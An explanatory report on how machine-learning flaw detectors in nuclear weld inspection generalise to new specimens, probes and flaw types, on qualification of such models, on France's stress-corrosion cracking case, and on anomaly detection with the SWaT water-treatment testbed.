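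Testing more points on more bridges would give a more precise error rate for common damage, but it would be a slow way to learn about rare kinds. Casting and striking slabs with defects that were not in the training sounds would be quicker. The corporation could also test the device on a bridge due for demolition, then cut cores from the deck, including at points where neither method had detected damage.

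## Ultrasonic inspection of nuclear welds: models tested on other flaws and specimens

Two US national laboratories trained models on one kind of flaw in welded steel and tested them on another, using ultrasonic scans like those that nuclear plants rely on. This kind of test is missing for photographs of cracks. In several of the laboratories' tests, the models detected no flaws. Most of the evidence suggests that the weld, the probe and the preparation of the images contributed much more to these failures than the unfamiliar type of flaw did.

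### From echoes to a cross-section

Nuclear operators inspect the welds in pipes and vessels during outages, when the reactor is shut down. An inspector moves a probe over the steel beside the weld, and the probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal at an angle, typically 45, 60 or 70 degrees. Features such as the opposite wall, the edge of the weld or a crack reflect the pulses, and the delay of each echo shows how far away the reflector is.

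An A-scan plots the echoes of a single pulse against time. As the probe moves towards the weld in small steps, software stacks the A-scans side by side to form a B-scan, an image of a slice through the wall. A crack that starts at the inner surface usually produces a strong echo where it meets that surface and a weaker one from its tip.

The coarse grains of stainless steel weld metal scatter sound, so a crack on the far side of the weld from the probe returns a fainter and noisier echo than one on the near side. The weld root and the weld boundary also produce echoes, which an analyst has to tell apart from the echoes of cracks.

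Cracked welds from real plants are scarce, so laboratories put flaws into test specimens. The simplest is a saw cut, a straight slot that reflects sound cleanly. A machined notch is similar, a thin slot eroded by electric sparks. Technicians make a thermal fatigue crack by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal until a real crack grows. Its rough, irregular faces make it more like the cracks an inspector would find in service.

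### The Oak Ridge experiment

*An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) reports the project's first study, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory conducted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The study used six specimens with 26 flaws. The table uses the letters the project adopted later, and its image counts are for one probe setting.

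| Specimen | Type | Wall | Flaws (depth as share of wall) | Images with flaw | Images without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stainless steel plate | 73 mm | 4 saw cuts (30%) | 406 | 288 |
| B | Stainless steel plate | 29 mm | 4 saw cuts (29%) | 406 | 288 |
| C | Pipe joined to a cast steel valve | 39 mm | 3 fatigue cracks (13–66%) | 138 | 352 |
| D | Stainless steel pipe | 36 mm | 3 fatigue cracks (15–64%), 4 saw cuts (8–28%) | 278 | 410 |
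| E | Dissimilar metal weld | 36–38 mm | 4 fatigue cracks (20–60%) | 92 | 712 |
| F | Dissimilar metal weld | 39–40 mm | 2 notches (18–30%), 2 fatigue cracks (23–36%) | 246 | 323 |

A dissimilar metal weld joins carbon steel to stainless steel, as where a pipe meets the nozzle of a reactor vessel.

The 26 flaws yielded more than 1,500 flawed images because each image is one slice, and a saw cut 100 millimetres long fills about a hundred slices. Neighbouring slices look almost the same, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would. The detection rates below are also calculated per image rather than per flaw. If a model flags half the slices through a crack, an analyst who checks those slices will still see the crack.

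Before training, the researchers scaled all scans to the same signal strength, cropped out surface noise and repeated echoes, and shrank each image to 400 by 200 points. They mirrored images in which the flaw faced the other way. They then trained a small convolutional network to classify images as "flaw" or "no flaw". This type of network slides filters over an image to detect local patterns. When they trained it on specimen A, they held back the fourth saw cut to check progress. The network reached 95% accuracy on the training images and 81% on the held-back cut.

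Most tests used whole specimens excluded from training. The separation was not perfect, because the network's design had been tuned on data from four specimens, probably including some of those used for testing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (saw cuts) | B (saw cuts) | 83% | 5% |
| A (saw cuts) | C (fatigue cracks) | 31% | 8% |
| A (saw cuts) | D (both) | 89% | 14% |
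| C (fatigue cracks) | A (saw cuts) | 88% | 67% |
| C (fatigue cracks) | B (saw cuts) | 100% | 99% |
| C (fatigue cracks) | D (both) | 0% | 0% |
| D, fatigue cracks only | A (saw cuts) | 2% | 0% |
| D, fatigue cracks only | B (saw cuts) | 20% | 0% |
| D, fatigue cracks only | C (fatigue cracks) | 0% | 0% |
| D, fatigue cracks only | D, saw cuts only | 92% | 11% |

Some of the worst results were not apparent from accuracy alone. The model trained on D's fatigue cracks was 77% accurate on specimen C but detected none of the flawed images.

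### Flaw type or specimen?

The 31% in the second row may be partly due to flaw type, since the model had learned saw cuts and may have missed the fatigue cracks because they were new to it. Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024), in *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, list flaw type among the critical factors, along with size and location. But specimen C differs from specimen A in much more than its flaws. It is a pipe section rather than a plate, its wall is about half as thick, one side of the joint is cast steel, and its cracks lie on the far side of the weld from the probe.

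Specimen D allows a better comparison because it contains both fatigue cracks and saw cuts in one pipe. The model trained on A's saw cuts flagged 100%, 83% and 84% of the images of D's three fatigue cracks, and 72%, 89%, 95% and 100% of the images of its four saw cuts. The averages, weighted by flaw length, are about 86% for the cracks and 90% for the saw cuts, even though the model had not trained on any fatigue cracks.

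In the last two rows of the table, a model trained only on D's fatigue cracks detected the flaw in 92% of the images of saw cuts, a new flaw type, from the same pipe, but in none of the images of fatigue cracks from specimen C. The 92% doesn't show how well the model would perform on other pipes, because the training and test images shared a weld and its background echoes. Sun and colleagues recommend against splitting a specimen this way when the aim is a fair evaluation. Even so, these two results also suggest that flaw type was not the main obstacle.

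The tests on dissimilar metal welds also showed poor transfer between specimens. Sun and colleagues treat machined notches as a type of saw cut, but the model trained on specimen A flagged only 7% of the images of one notch in specimen F and none of the other. It also flagged only 7% of the flawed images in specimen E. A model trained on all seven flaws in specimen D flagged 39% of the flawed images in E but none in F.

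Sun and colleagues suggest that the model did poorly on specimen C because its cracks were relatively small and on the far side of the weld. Their measurements count against the first explanation. Two of the three cracks extend through a larger fraction of the wall's thickness than any saw cut in specimen A. The largest crack, 70 millimetres long and two thirds of the way through the wall, had the lowest detection rate (16%), and the smallest had the highest (54%). The model found the cracks in specimen D, which were similar in depth and shorter.

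Flaw size does seem to affect detection when flaws are small. The saw cut in D with the 72% detection rate was the shallowest flaw in the experiment, at 7.5% of the wall thickness. Position also affected detection. The four saw cuts in specimen B are the same size, but the model flagged 54% of the images of the one inside the weld and over 90% of the images of each of the others. The far-side position is therefore the most likely cause of the failure on C, though the cast steel could also have contributed. The laboratory's dataset includes scans of C from both sides of the weld, so running one model on both sets would show how much of the loss comes from position, with the cracks and the specimen unchanged.

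These results do not prove that models work equally well on new flaw types. Saw cuts and fatigue cracks give similar echoes because both are roughly flat breaks that run in from a surface. Sun and colleagues left out pores, trapped slag and places where the weld had failed to fuse, all of which reflect sound differently. The experiment also provides no evidence on cracks from other mechanisms that might branch or lie at another angle.

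### The same flaw through another probe

The clearest failures came from changing the type of ultrasonic wave, even when the steel stayed the same. Ultrasonic probes can send shear waves, in which the metal vibrates across the direction of travel, or longitudinal waves, in which it vibrates along it. Sun and colleagues trained a model on shear-wave scans of specimen A and tested it on longitudinal-wave scans. On specimens B, C and D, the model detected none of the flawed images and raised no false alarms. On specimen A, with the same saw cuts it had trained on, it detected 35% of the flawed images and missed one cut completely.

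This is nearly pure covariate shift. The longitudinal probe produced a noisier image, partly because some of its waves become shear waves when they reflect and so arrive at different times.

Changing the angle reduced performance similarly. With the shear probe on specimen A, a model trained at 45 degrees detected no flaws at 60 or 70 degrees. A model trained at 60 degrees flagged 99% of the flawed images at 45 degrees, but also 84% of the sound ones. The only successful transfer was from 70 degrees to 45, with a detection rate of 80% and 4% false alarms. Sun and colleagues could not explain why this transfer worked when the reverse failed completely.

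The network was also sensitive to how the test images were prepared. When the researchers did not crop the top and bottom of the images, the detection rate fell from 83% to zero on specimen B, from 31% to zero on C, and from 89% to 40% on D. A likely reason is that software shrinks every image to 400 by 200 points, so a flaw occupies fewer points in an uncropped image. Based on the crop sizes in the report, the echoes would shrink to about a third of their usual height in B and C and to about half in D, which fits with detection falling proportionally less on D. Skipping the adjustment for signal strength cut detection on B to 28% but slightly improved it on D.

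A wrong setting can disable the model without alerting the operator, but the operational design domain can specify the probe, angle and image preparation, and software can check all of them before each scan. No such check exists for the far side of a weld with unusual grain, or for an unexpected kind of crack.

### More data and more varied data

Sun and colleagues doubled the training set by using both plates, A and B, but this did little good. The detection rate on specimen C rose from 31% to 95%, while the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 50%. Overall accuracy fell to 62%, below the 72% that a program would have scored by always answering "no flaw". The model still did better than chance, since random flagging with the same false alarm rate would have found only half of the flawed images. B's saw cuts are nearly the same length and relative depth as A's and sit in similar places, so the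 extra images added little variety.

Training on more varied flaws helped more. The model trained on C's fatigue cracks had flagged almost everything in the two plates. Sun and colleagues continued training that model on the four saw cuts from specimen D. Its false alarm rate then fell from 67% to 9% on specimen A, with 89% detection, and from 99% to 22% on specimen B, with 83% detection. Most of this improvement could come from adding saw cuts, because the plates contain saw cuts. But the combined model also beat one trained on D's saw cuts alone across a range of thresholds, so C's fatigue cracks helped somewhat.

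A different choice of inputs may avoid part of the problem. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, trained models on about 500 images from one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three. Before training, they reduced each scan to a few summary measurements of how the echo changes as the probe passes over the weld. They report good generalisation across specimens. If that holds for cracks on the far side of a weld, the Oak Ridge failures are better explained by one network and its inputs than by the limits of learning from ultrasound.

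### A zero with 73% accuracy

In June 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Oak Ridge presented further tests in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025). A network trained on specimen A and tested on specimen C labelled all 480 images "no flaw". Its accuracy was 73%, although it missed all 128 flawed images. The earlier network had found 31% of flawed images with the same pair of specimens. The slides show data from a different type of probe beside the new result, which may account for the drop.

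Specimen D was again much easier. Three methods each flagged between 97% and 100% of its images with flaws. Two of them raised no false alarms, but the third also flagged 56% of the images without flaws.

Elen and colleagues also artificially varied the training data by shifting the images sideways, changing the signal strength, and adding noise and filtering. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random flawed image scores higher than a random sound one (0.5 would be guesswork), rose from between 0.6 and 0.98, depending on the test, to between 0.97 and 0.999. Such changes imitate another probe setting or a noisier weld fairly well, but they can't create the echo of a kind of flaw that nobody recorded.

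### Testing a commercial system

Commercial products have far more training data and development behind them than these laboratory research networks. Elen and colleagues tested one, Box, made by the Finnish company Trueflaw. They collected scans of dissimilar metal welds, mostly on pipes 12 to 14 inches across, following the same procedure that had produced Box's training data. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, and a few were notches. A senior inspector compared every indication in the software's output with the flaws' known positions.

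Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 flaws in all. Its precision, the share of its counted indications that were real flaws, was 0.44, which means about 47 false calls alongside the 37 flaws it found. These figures are per flaw, so they cannot be compared directly with Oak Ridge's detection rates, which are per image. The inspector excluded repeat indications of the same flaw from the false calls, so an analyst using the tool would have had more than 84 boxes to review.

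A newer version, which the laboratory received in mid-2025, found every flaw. Elen notes in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that it also raised more false calls than its predecessor, so the result could reflect a better model, a lower threshold or both. Even if a model found all of 40 independent flaws, its true detection rate could still be about 93%.

The test shows that a well-trained product transfers to new specimens much better than the Oak Ridge networks did. However, the test resembled the training conditions. The scans followed the training procedure, and an earlier description of the product's development for these welds mentions thermal fatigue flaws among the training data. Elen and colleagues left out scans from the cast stainless steel side of the joints, which no inspection procedure covers. It would be useful to know how Box performs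 on specimen C.

Commercial developers also struggle with small flaws. Seuaciuc-Osorio (2025), in *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis*, describes a model for inspecting welds in the steel cylinder around a reactor core. He rates its detection as good but wants it to improve at distinguishing small flaws from echoes caused by the part's shape.

### How a model qualifies for use

An inspection method for critical components in a nuclear plant has to pass qualification, in which an outside body checks that the equipment, procedure and people can together find the flaws it targets. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), adapts this process to learned models. ENIQ's recommended practices guide plant owners, inspection companies and qualification bodies.

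The qualification process starts with a description of the defects the inspection must find and their minimum size. The developer then trains the model and freezes it, so that the same scan always gives the same output. A written justification describes the algorithm, the training data and the evidence of performance. Finally, the qualification body runs a blind trial on data the developer has not seen, and may require the system to find every flaw at or above the minimum size.

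Traditional qualification needs fairly few test flaws because engineers choose those hardest to detect for physical reasons, such as a poor angle to the beam, and argue from physics that an inspector who can find them can find the rest. That argument is weaker for a learned model, which can miss an echo that any human analyst would notice, so ENIQ expects more experimental evidence. It also suggests that a flaw type with few examples in the training data may count as a worst case for the model, even if it is physically easy to detect. A trial that followed this advice would include cases from what the York review, described earlier, calls the grey zone.

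ENIQ also recommends monitoring the false call rate while the model is in use. A weld scan contains far more sound metal than flaws, so a model given unfamiliar data has many more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw. A rising false call rate should therefore be the first sign of a problem.

Oak Ridge's results support this only in part. Some unfamiliar specimens and angles caused many false alarms. But with the other probe, with uncropped images and in several transfers between specimens, detections and false alarms both fell to zero. An operator who watched only for a rise in alarms would have concluded that the weld was clean. An unusually low alarm rate deserves investigation as well, and it should be noticeable, because working systems normally flag a few percent of the data even when nothing is wrong.

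### Dividing the work between model and analyst

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which conducts research for the power industry, has worked with Trueflaw to develop a model that analyses ultrasonic inspection data. The data come from the penetrations in a reactor vessel's head, the openings in the steel lid through which the control mechanisms pass. EPRI's 2022 technical brief *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* describes how the model screens all the data and flags suspicious regions, and a qualified inspector decides what each flagged region shows.

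In a 2022 field trial at a US plant, the model screened scans of 78 penetrations, equivalent to 4.4 miles of data, and flagged about 2%, or 463 feet. Analysts spent about four minutes on each penetration, while EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) cites an estimate of 90 minutes for a full manual review. Nearly everything the model flags is harmless, but unlike the alarms in the earlier bridge example, 463 feet of data can be checked carefully in a working day.

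The trial's analysts reached the same results as the plant's regular inspectors, who worked separately. As in Seoul, this agreement cannot reveal a flaw that both missed. A second test in the brief avoids this weakness. EPRI ran the model on old scans from a plant where analysts had overlooked or misjudged cracks in several successive inspections. The model flagged every cracked region in every inspection. Most of those scans used a setup poorly represented in the training data, and the model flagged 13% of the data, compared with 5% or less elsewhere. Here the unfamiliar input did produce the extra false calls that ENIQ predicts.

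EPRI also has some evidence on unfamiliar flaws. All the real flaws in the training data ran along the tube, so the developers covered cracks that run around it with virtual flaws, which are artificial flaw signals that software inserts into recorded scans. They then tested the model on more than five times the data that a standard US qualification requires. The test included cracks around the tube, cracks at odd angles and craze cracking (a network of fine surface cracks), and the model flagged all of them. At least some of these flaws were probably new to the model or had appeared in training only as virtual flaws, so this is the best result so far for generalisation to other flaws. However, the model flagged between 13% and 59% of the data. The specimens were full of flaws, which explains much of this, but flagging more than half of a specimen also makes it easier to catch every flaw.

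During the US trial, a harmless feature at the end of the tubes kept triggering flags. The team retrained the model on site with three files from the previous outage, which cut the share of flagged data from 5% to 2%, and checked on benchmark data that detection had not suffered. In a qualified inspection, this retraining would have invalidated the qualification. That restriction makes sense because a model that has learned to ignore one pattern might also ignore a flaw that resembles it, and a benchmark will reveal this only if it contains such a flaw.

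If the procedure tells the inspector to review only the regions the model flags, the inspector makes the final decision on those regions, but no person looks at the other 98%. ENIQ says that in this arrangement the model takes over responsibility for the areas it does not flag. It concludes that a model needs qualification however a plant uses it, because even a model used as an independent second check can influence the analysts. EPRI is more permissive and lists uses that in its view need no qualification, such as helping a utility review its contractor's work.

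### First qualified use, at Ringhals

The first qualified use took place at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden on 3 June 2025, according to *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a report from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system, the Swedish Qualification Centre approved it, and Wesdyne carried out the inspection.

Ringhals had no suitable test pieces of its own, so EPRI shipped the ones it uses in the United States. EPRI Journal describes a qualification in two stages. In the open stage, inspectors practised on test pieces with known flaws. In the blind stage, the model had to flag every flaw before any analyst could begin, and it did. The analysts then made their own judgments. They had access to the complete data as well as the flagged regions, and all of them passed.

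Vattenfall, the plant's owner, used the system in two consecutive outages at two reactors. At first the analysts didn't trust it and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the company relied on it from the start. Those days of double checking were reasonable evidence that the model worked on ordinary scans from this plant but, like the Seoul trial, weak evidence about rare flaws, which the analysts may never have encountered. Growing trust also brings a risk of automation bias.

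The United States has moved more slowly towards formal approval. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists the presentations at a technical meeting between the regulator and the industry on 21 and 22 January 2026. They covered the assisted inspection of vessel heads, human factors, both laboratories' evaluations, and the regulator's view of machine learning in inspection. One was titled "AI Qualification Protocol Development", so the US evidently did not yet have a settled procedure for qualifying such models.

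### Flaws outside the specification

Qualification tests usually don't cover kinds of flaw outside the specification. EPRI expects a US qualification to require that the model flag every flawed region within the scope of the procedure. ENIQ asks for training data that cover the defects in the plant's description, and bases the trial on the same description. Passing shows that a model can find the specified flaws, but not whether it will flag cracks of another kind or in another place, such as the stress corrosion cracks that developed in French reactors.

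Conventional inspection has the same limit, since its procedures and test pieces are also based on a list of expected defects. However, an analyst who reviews all the data may notice an unexpected echo that the procedure does not mention, while an analyst who reviews only flagged regions depends on the model to flag it. No published test compares the two approaches on flaws outside a specification.

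Qualification bodies could gather that evidence with little extra effort. ENIQ already allows them to include flaws below the target size in a blind trial, without requiring the system to find them, to learn how much margin the system has. They could also include a few flaws of kinds the specification omits, again without requiring the system to find them, and record whether the model flags them and whether analysts working from the full data notice them.

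## Stress corrosion in French reactors: an inspection designed for another kind of crack

In 2021, inspectors using hand-held ultrasonic probes found an unexpected kind of crack in French nuclear reactors. No learned model was involved, but the case shows how people and procedures handle a type of crack that nobody had prepared for. It is also well documented, because EDF, the utility that runs France's nuclear plants, had to explain it to its regulator and to parliament.

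### The discovery at Civaux

Every ten years, EDF shuts down each reactor for an extended inspection. The 2021 inspection of Civaux 1, a 1,450-megawatt reactor, included welds on the safety injection pipes, which carry borated water into the reactor if it loses coolant. These pipes are 30 centimetres across, with walls about 3 centimetres thick. The welds lie between the reactor's primary circuit and the first valve, so operators could not isolate a break there.

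The inspectors were looking for cracks caused by thermal fatigue, but near the welds on the pipe elbows they recorded indications that *Stress corrosion cracking affecting some French reactors* (Dubois, 2023) describes as large and unexpected. An indication is a signal, usually an echo, that may or may not come from a flaw. EDF reported the indications to ASN, the nuclear safety regulator, on 21 October, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (ASN, 2022). EDF cut out the elbows and sent them to its laboratory at Chinon. In November, before the laboratory had results, EDF also shut Civaux 2, a reactor of the same design, and found similar indications.

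On 15 December, EDF told the regulator that the cracks came from stress corrosion. Cédric Lewandowski, an EDF executive, later told a parliamentary hearing that they were five to six millimetres deep and ran around the whole circumference of the pipe (OPECST, *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte*, 2022). Within days, EDF shut the two reactors at Chooz, the only others of that design. Inspectors had also found an indication on the same pipes at Penly 1, a 1,300-megawatt reactor of a different design, and the laboratory confirmed stress corrosion there too. EDF then realised that the problem might affect its whole fleet.

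### Why the method suited one crack better than the other

Thermal fatigue can occur in these pipes where hot water swirls into the entrance and repeatedly changes the temperature of the metal. Stress corrosion occurs when a susceptible metal is under sustained tension in a chemical environment that attacks it, even without temperature changes. A crack can take decades to start and then grows by up to about a millimetre a year, according to *Endommagement par corrosion sous contrainte de tuyauteries connectées au circuit primaire principal* (2022) by IRSN, the public institute that then advised the regulator.

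Stainless steel usually resists stress corrosion in this kind of reactor, and EPRI had recorded only about 150 cases worldwide in thirty years. EDF had found one at Bugey 3 in 1983, where pollutants had collected in a pipe. After more cases in the late 1990s, EDF surveyed its plants zone by zone and concluded that the safety injection lines were not at risk. The inspection programme for those lines therefore covered only thermal fatigue.

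A stress corrosion crack of this type follows the boundaries between the metal's grains, so its path is jagged. At the hearing, IRSN's director explained that such a path does not reflect the ultrasonic beam cleanly. The echo can be lost in the noise from the steel's grains, and an inspector who expects only fatigue cracks can easily dismiss an odd echo as noise.

### Echoes classified as spurious

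In January 2022, ASN stated that the method was less effective on stress corrosion and that earlier inspectors might have classified the resulting indications as spurious. Inspectors had recorded such "spurious" indications at both Chooz reactors during previous ten-yearly outages. New checks at Chooz B2 found indications like those at Civaux, and laboratory analysis later confirmed stress corrosion at Chooz B1. The probes at Chooz had therefore probably detected the cracks, but people had misinterpreted the echoes.

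The previous ten-yearly inspection at Civaux 1, in 2011, found no defect, but nobody knows whether a crack existed then. EDF's experts estimated that the cracks grow about half a millimetre a year, though Lewandowski said this was not yet settled. At that rate, a crack five or six millimetres deep would have started between 2009 and 2011. But the laboratory work also suggested that compression inside the wall slows or stops these cracks after a few millimetres, so they could be much older. Yves Marignac, an analyst at the négaWatt institute, told the hearing that about ten reactors had run for 15 to 20 years with undetected cracks. That is possible, but the growth rate is too uncertain to confirm it.

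Re-examining old results was difficult because the older method left few records. Inspectors moved a simple probe back and forth by hand. They saved no signals, made no images and could not measure a crack's depth, as IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2023) explains. EDF assigned dozens of people to reread ten years of inspection archives, which contained the inspectors' written findings but not the echoes. These reviewers could locate an indication that an inspector had noted and dismissed, but they could not analyse it again. They could not find echoes that an inspector had dismissed without noting.

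Even so, EDF said the archives helped it select seven more reactors to shut. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* (2022) lists six reactors EDF chose for early inspection after this review. One of them was Bugey 4, where the sections EDF cut out showed no stress corrosion.

### Cutting out the pipe

EDF first tried to make the existing ultrasonic method more sensitive. This produced many false positives, and IRSN (2023) concluded that the adjusted method could neither detect stress corrosion reliably nor measure its depth. Without knowing the depth, EDF could not show that a cracked pipe would hold in an emergency. Bernard Doroszczuk, then head of ASN, told the hearing that they had been working blind for nearly six months, so EDF could not have been asked to justify keeping the reactors running.

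The remaining option was to cut out more pipe. In the first half of 2022, laboratories examined 115 welds and studied 230 samples under the microscope. Examining the metal directly is a much stronger check than comparing two inspections, as the Seoul bridge trial did. A cut through the weld shows a crack whether or not the crack returned an echo. It also shows the crack's path through the metal, from which a metallurgist can identify the mechanism. According to France's Court of Auditors, in *La maintenance du parc électronucléaire d'EDF en France* (2025), only destructive analysis can identify stress corrosion conclusively. But the plant must be shut down, workers are exposed to radiation, and the results cover only the welds that EDF removes.

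EDF also used the removed welds as a reliable reference for developing a new ultrasonic method. The probe has 32 transmitting and 32 receiving elements. It travels around the pipe and records signals at 700 to 1,000 positions, so that analysts can study the images later. After comparing 142 ultrasonic diagnoses with measurements on cut sections, EDF concluded that the method detects stress corrosion cracks at least two millimetres deep and measures their depth to within a millimetre. But the method alone cannot distinguish stress corrosion from a manufacturing defect, and it cannot cover every part of every weld. For doubtful cases, IRSN recommended an additional examination of the pipe's surface.

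### The cost, and a crack where the theory predicted none

EDF told the hearing that it had stopped twelve reactors. The Court of Auditors counts about fifteen, including those whose planned outages EDF extended. EDF estimates the lost output in 2022 at about 90 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of a normal year's production. Inspections and repairs cost about €1.3 billion for 2022 to 2025. The lost production reduced earnings by far more, because electricity prices were exceptionally high at the time. EDF estimates the reduction at €34.4 billion for 2021 to 2024, and the Court at €38.4 billion. No accident tested the cracked pipes, but calculations by EDF and IRSN indicated that the core of a 1,300-megawatt reactor would not have melted even if two injection lines had broken at once.

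The laboratory results pointed to pipe layout as the main cause. In the newer designs, hot and cooler water can settle in layers inside a pipe, which puts extra stress on the welds. EDF therefore prioritized the sixteen reactors with the most vulnerable layouts.

Early in 2023, EDF found a far deeper crack at Penly 1, on a line that it had considered safe because of its layout. The crack was 23 millimetres deep in a wall 27 millimetres thick. Builders had repaired the weld twice during construction, which probably left additional stress in the metal. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2023), EDF found the crack when it analysed a section of pipe that it had already cut out. The theory based on layout had correctly identified many vulnerable welds, but an inspection programme that relied on it alone would have missed the worst one. EDF then listed 320 repaired welds on the two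 affected systems and scheduled them for inspection.

The regulator's report on 2024 describes about ten fatigue cracks, the familiar kind, some of them on welds that EDF was not specifically monitoring. By then, ASN reports, an inspection programme covering over 1,200 welds had found 80 cracks more than two millimetres deep.

Argus Media's *Possible French nuclear reactor defects found* (2025) reports that tests at Civaux 2 in June 2025 gave two new indications of cracking. One proved to be a fatigue crack and the other stress corrosion, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n'est plus un problème selon l'ASNR*. The same article describes a crack 2.8 millimetres deep, found in October 2025 in a section that EDF had replaced at the end of 2021. If those dates are right, stress corrosion can start and reach that depth in less than four years.

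In January 2026, the head of ASNR, the regulator that replaced ASN, said that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants. ASNR considers the situation under control because EDF knows which pipes are sensitive and can now inspect and replace them. The causes are still being studied. IRSN argued that oxygen in the water might contribute, while EDF gave more weight to the layout of the pipes.

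### What a classifier could have done

A classifier could have helped most at the first step, by flagging an odd echo for further examination. This was impossible with the older method because inspectors saved no signals for a model to analyse. If they had saved the signals, a model trained on thermal fatigue cracks might have flagged the stress corrosion too, but this is uncertain because stress corrosion produces weaker and more irregular echoes.

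A model trained on EDF's past results could have made matters worse. The echoes from Chooz would have been labeled "spurious" in the training data, and the model would have learned to classify similar echoes the same way at every plant. But once the laboratory had established the correct labels, a retrained model could have searched ten years of recorded signals much faster than dozens of people could reread them.

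Even a model that flagged every crack could not have established what caused them. That required physical evidence from inside the metal, so someone with the authority to do so had to order the removal of a safety pipe. EDF had to decide that a few echoes justified cutting, and ASN had to authorise it. EDF then had to shut three sister reactors as winter approached. An OOD detector could have provided a reason for these decisions, but EDF and ASN would still have had to make them.

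Such authority also has practical limits. Marignac pointed out that EDF shut all four reactors of the Civaux design as a precaution, but not the twelve of Penly 1's type. He attributed the difference to pressure on the electricity supply. Lewandowski and Doroszczuk both denied trading safety for supply. The regulator has long argued that the power system needs enough spare capacity to stop several reactors at once. Without that capacity, operators may find it very hard to act even on a correct alarm.

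### Expertise and luck

EDF's experts identified the new fault within eight weeks of the first report to the regulator. This is strong evidence that people can recognise a kind of damage their procedures left out, but it does not show that inspectors do so reliably. Inspectors had already dismissed similar echoes at Chooz, and measuring their reliability would take controlled trials.

*Stress corrosion cracking in French reactors*, a presentation by the French regulator (Simon, 2024), calls the discovery accidental. EDF examined the affected welds only because it expected thermal fatigue there, and it checked just one weld on each line. If the stress corrosion had affected only welds outside the fatigue programme, the inspection would have missed it.

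EDF's engineers could investigate an anomaly without relying on the ultrasonic method or its list of expected faults, which a classifier could not do. An operator could use a model for routine screening and keep that ability, as long as its engineers still cut out and examine some suspicious welds. But this helps only after somebody suspects a problem, so Dubois recommends inspecting components important for safety even when engineers know of no mechanism that would damage them.

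EDF's later programme partly does this by checking a minimum sample of welds on lines it considers less vulnerable. Suppose that 1% of the welds in such a group are cracked. Checking 100 of them at random gives a 63% chance of including at least one cracked weld, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. The inspection method must also be able to detect the crack in that weld. Simon reports that European regulators therefore consider it good practice to qualify methods on real stress corrosion cracks rather than on notches or fatigue specimens.

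## A water treatment testbed: learning normal operation and flagging everything else

EDF's inspection programme covered only the kind of crack its engineers expected in those pipes. One approach to monitoring seems to need no list of expected faults. The developer trains a model only on data from normal operation, and the system raises an alarm whenever readings depart from what the model has learned. The detector's only job is then to recognise unfamiliar inputs, whereas in other systems a monitor does this for a separate classifier.

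Much of the research on this approach uses data from SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) describes the SWaT dataset as probably the most used of its kind. The results show that the approach removes the need for examples of faults but depends heavily on normal operation staying the same.

### The plant and its eleven days

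SWaT is a small working plant that produces about 19 litres of treated water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe its six stages. The plant stores raw water, doses it with chemicals, filters it through fine membranes, destroys leftover chlorine with ultraviolet light, removes dissolved impurities by reverse osmosis, and stores the result. A server records data from 51 sensors and actuators once a second. The sensors measure levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry, and the actuators are mostly pumps and valves.

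In December 2015, the researchers emptied the tanks and ran the plant for eleven days without a break. For the first seven days they ran it without attacks. Over the last four they staged attacks, mostly by intercepting sensor readings on the network and sending false ones to the controllers. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while the dataset's official page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41. Some attacks did not work as intended, which may explain the difference.

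In one attack, the researchers switched off the pump that empties the raw water tank and held the reported water level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes, so that the tank would overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. In another, they set the reported level in a later tank to 1,100 millimetres. The controller kept pumping water out while the real level fell below the low mark, which could eventually have damaged the pumps.

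Staged attacks are a convenient substitute for faults because the researchers know when each one started and ended. A level sensor that sticks at 700 millimetres would look much like the first attack. Other faults, such as gradual pump wear, have no counterpart in the dataset.

### From readings to an alarm

Two designs are common. In the first, which Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) explain in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, a network predicts the next readings of every sensor and actuator from the last few. In the second, a network called an autoencoder compresses a short window of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the window from them. For 51 channels with 12 readings each, a typical autoencoder compresses 612 numbers into 64. It can rebuild the window accurately only by exploiting regularities, such as a tank level that rises when the inlet valve is open. If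 a fault breaks those regularities, the rebuilt window should differ from the real one.

The system then turns the differences into a score. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, use the average squared error over D channels and the last L readings:

s_t = (1 / (D·L)) · Σ (x − x̂)²

Here x is a real reading and x̂ is the network's version of it. Averaging over the window smooths out momentary noise. The developer calculates the same score on normal data held back from training and sets the threshold near the top of the range of those scores, for example at the 99th percentile. If nothing changes, 1% of normal readings will raise an alarm.

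Suppose there are two sensors and a window of three readings from each, so each score is the average of six squared errors. The threshold is 0.05, and the errors are in units of each sensor's usual variation.

- In ordinary running every error is 0.1, and the score is 0.01.
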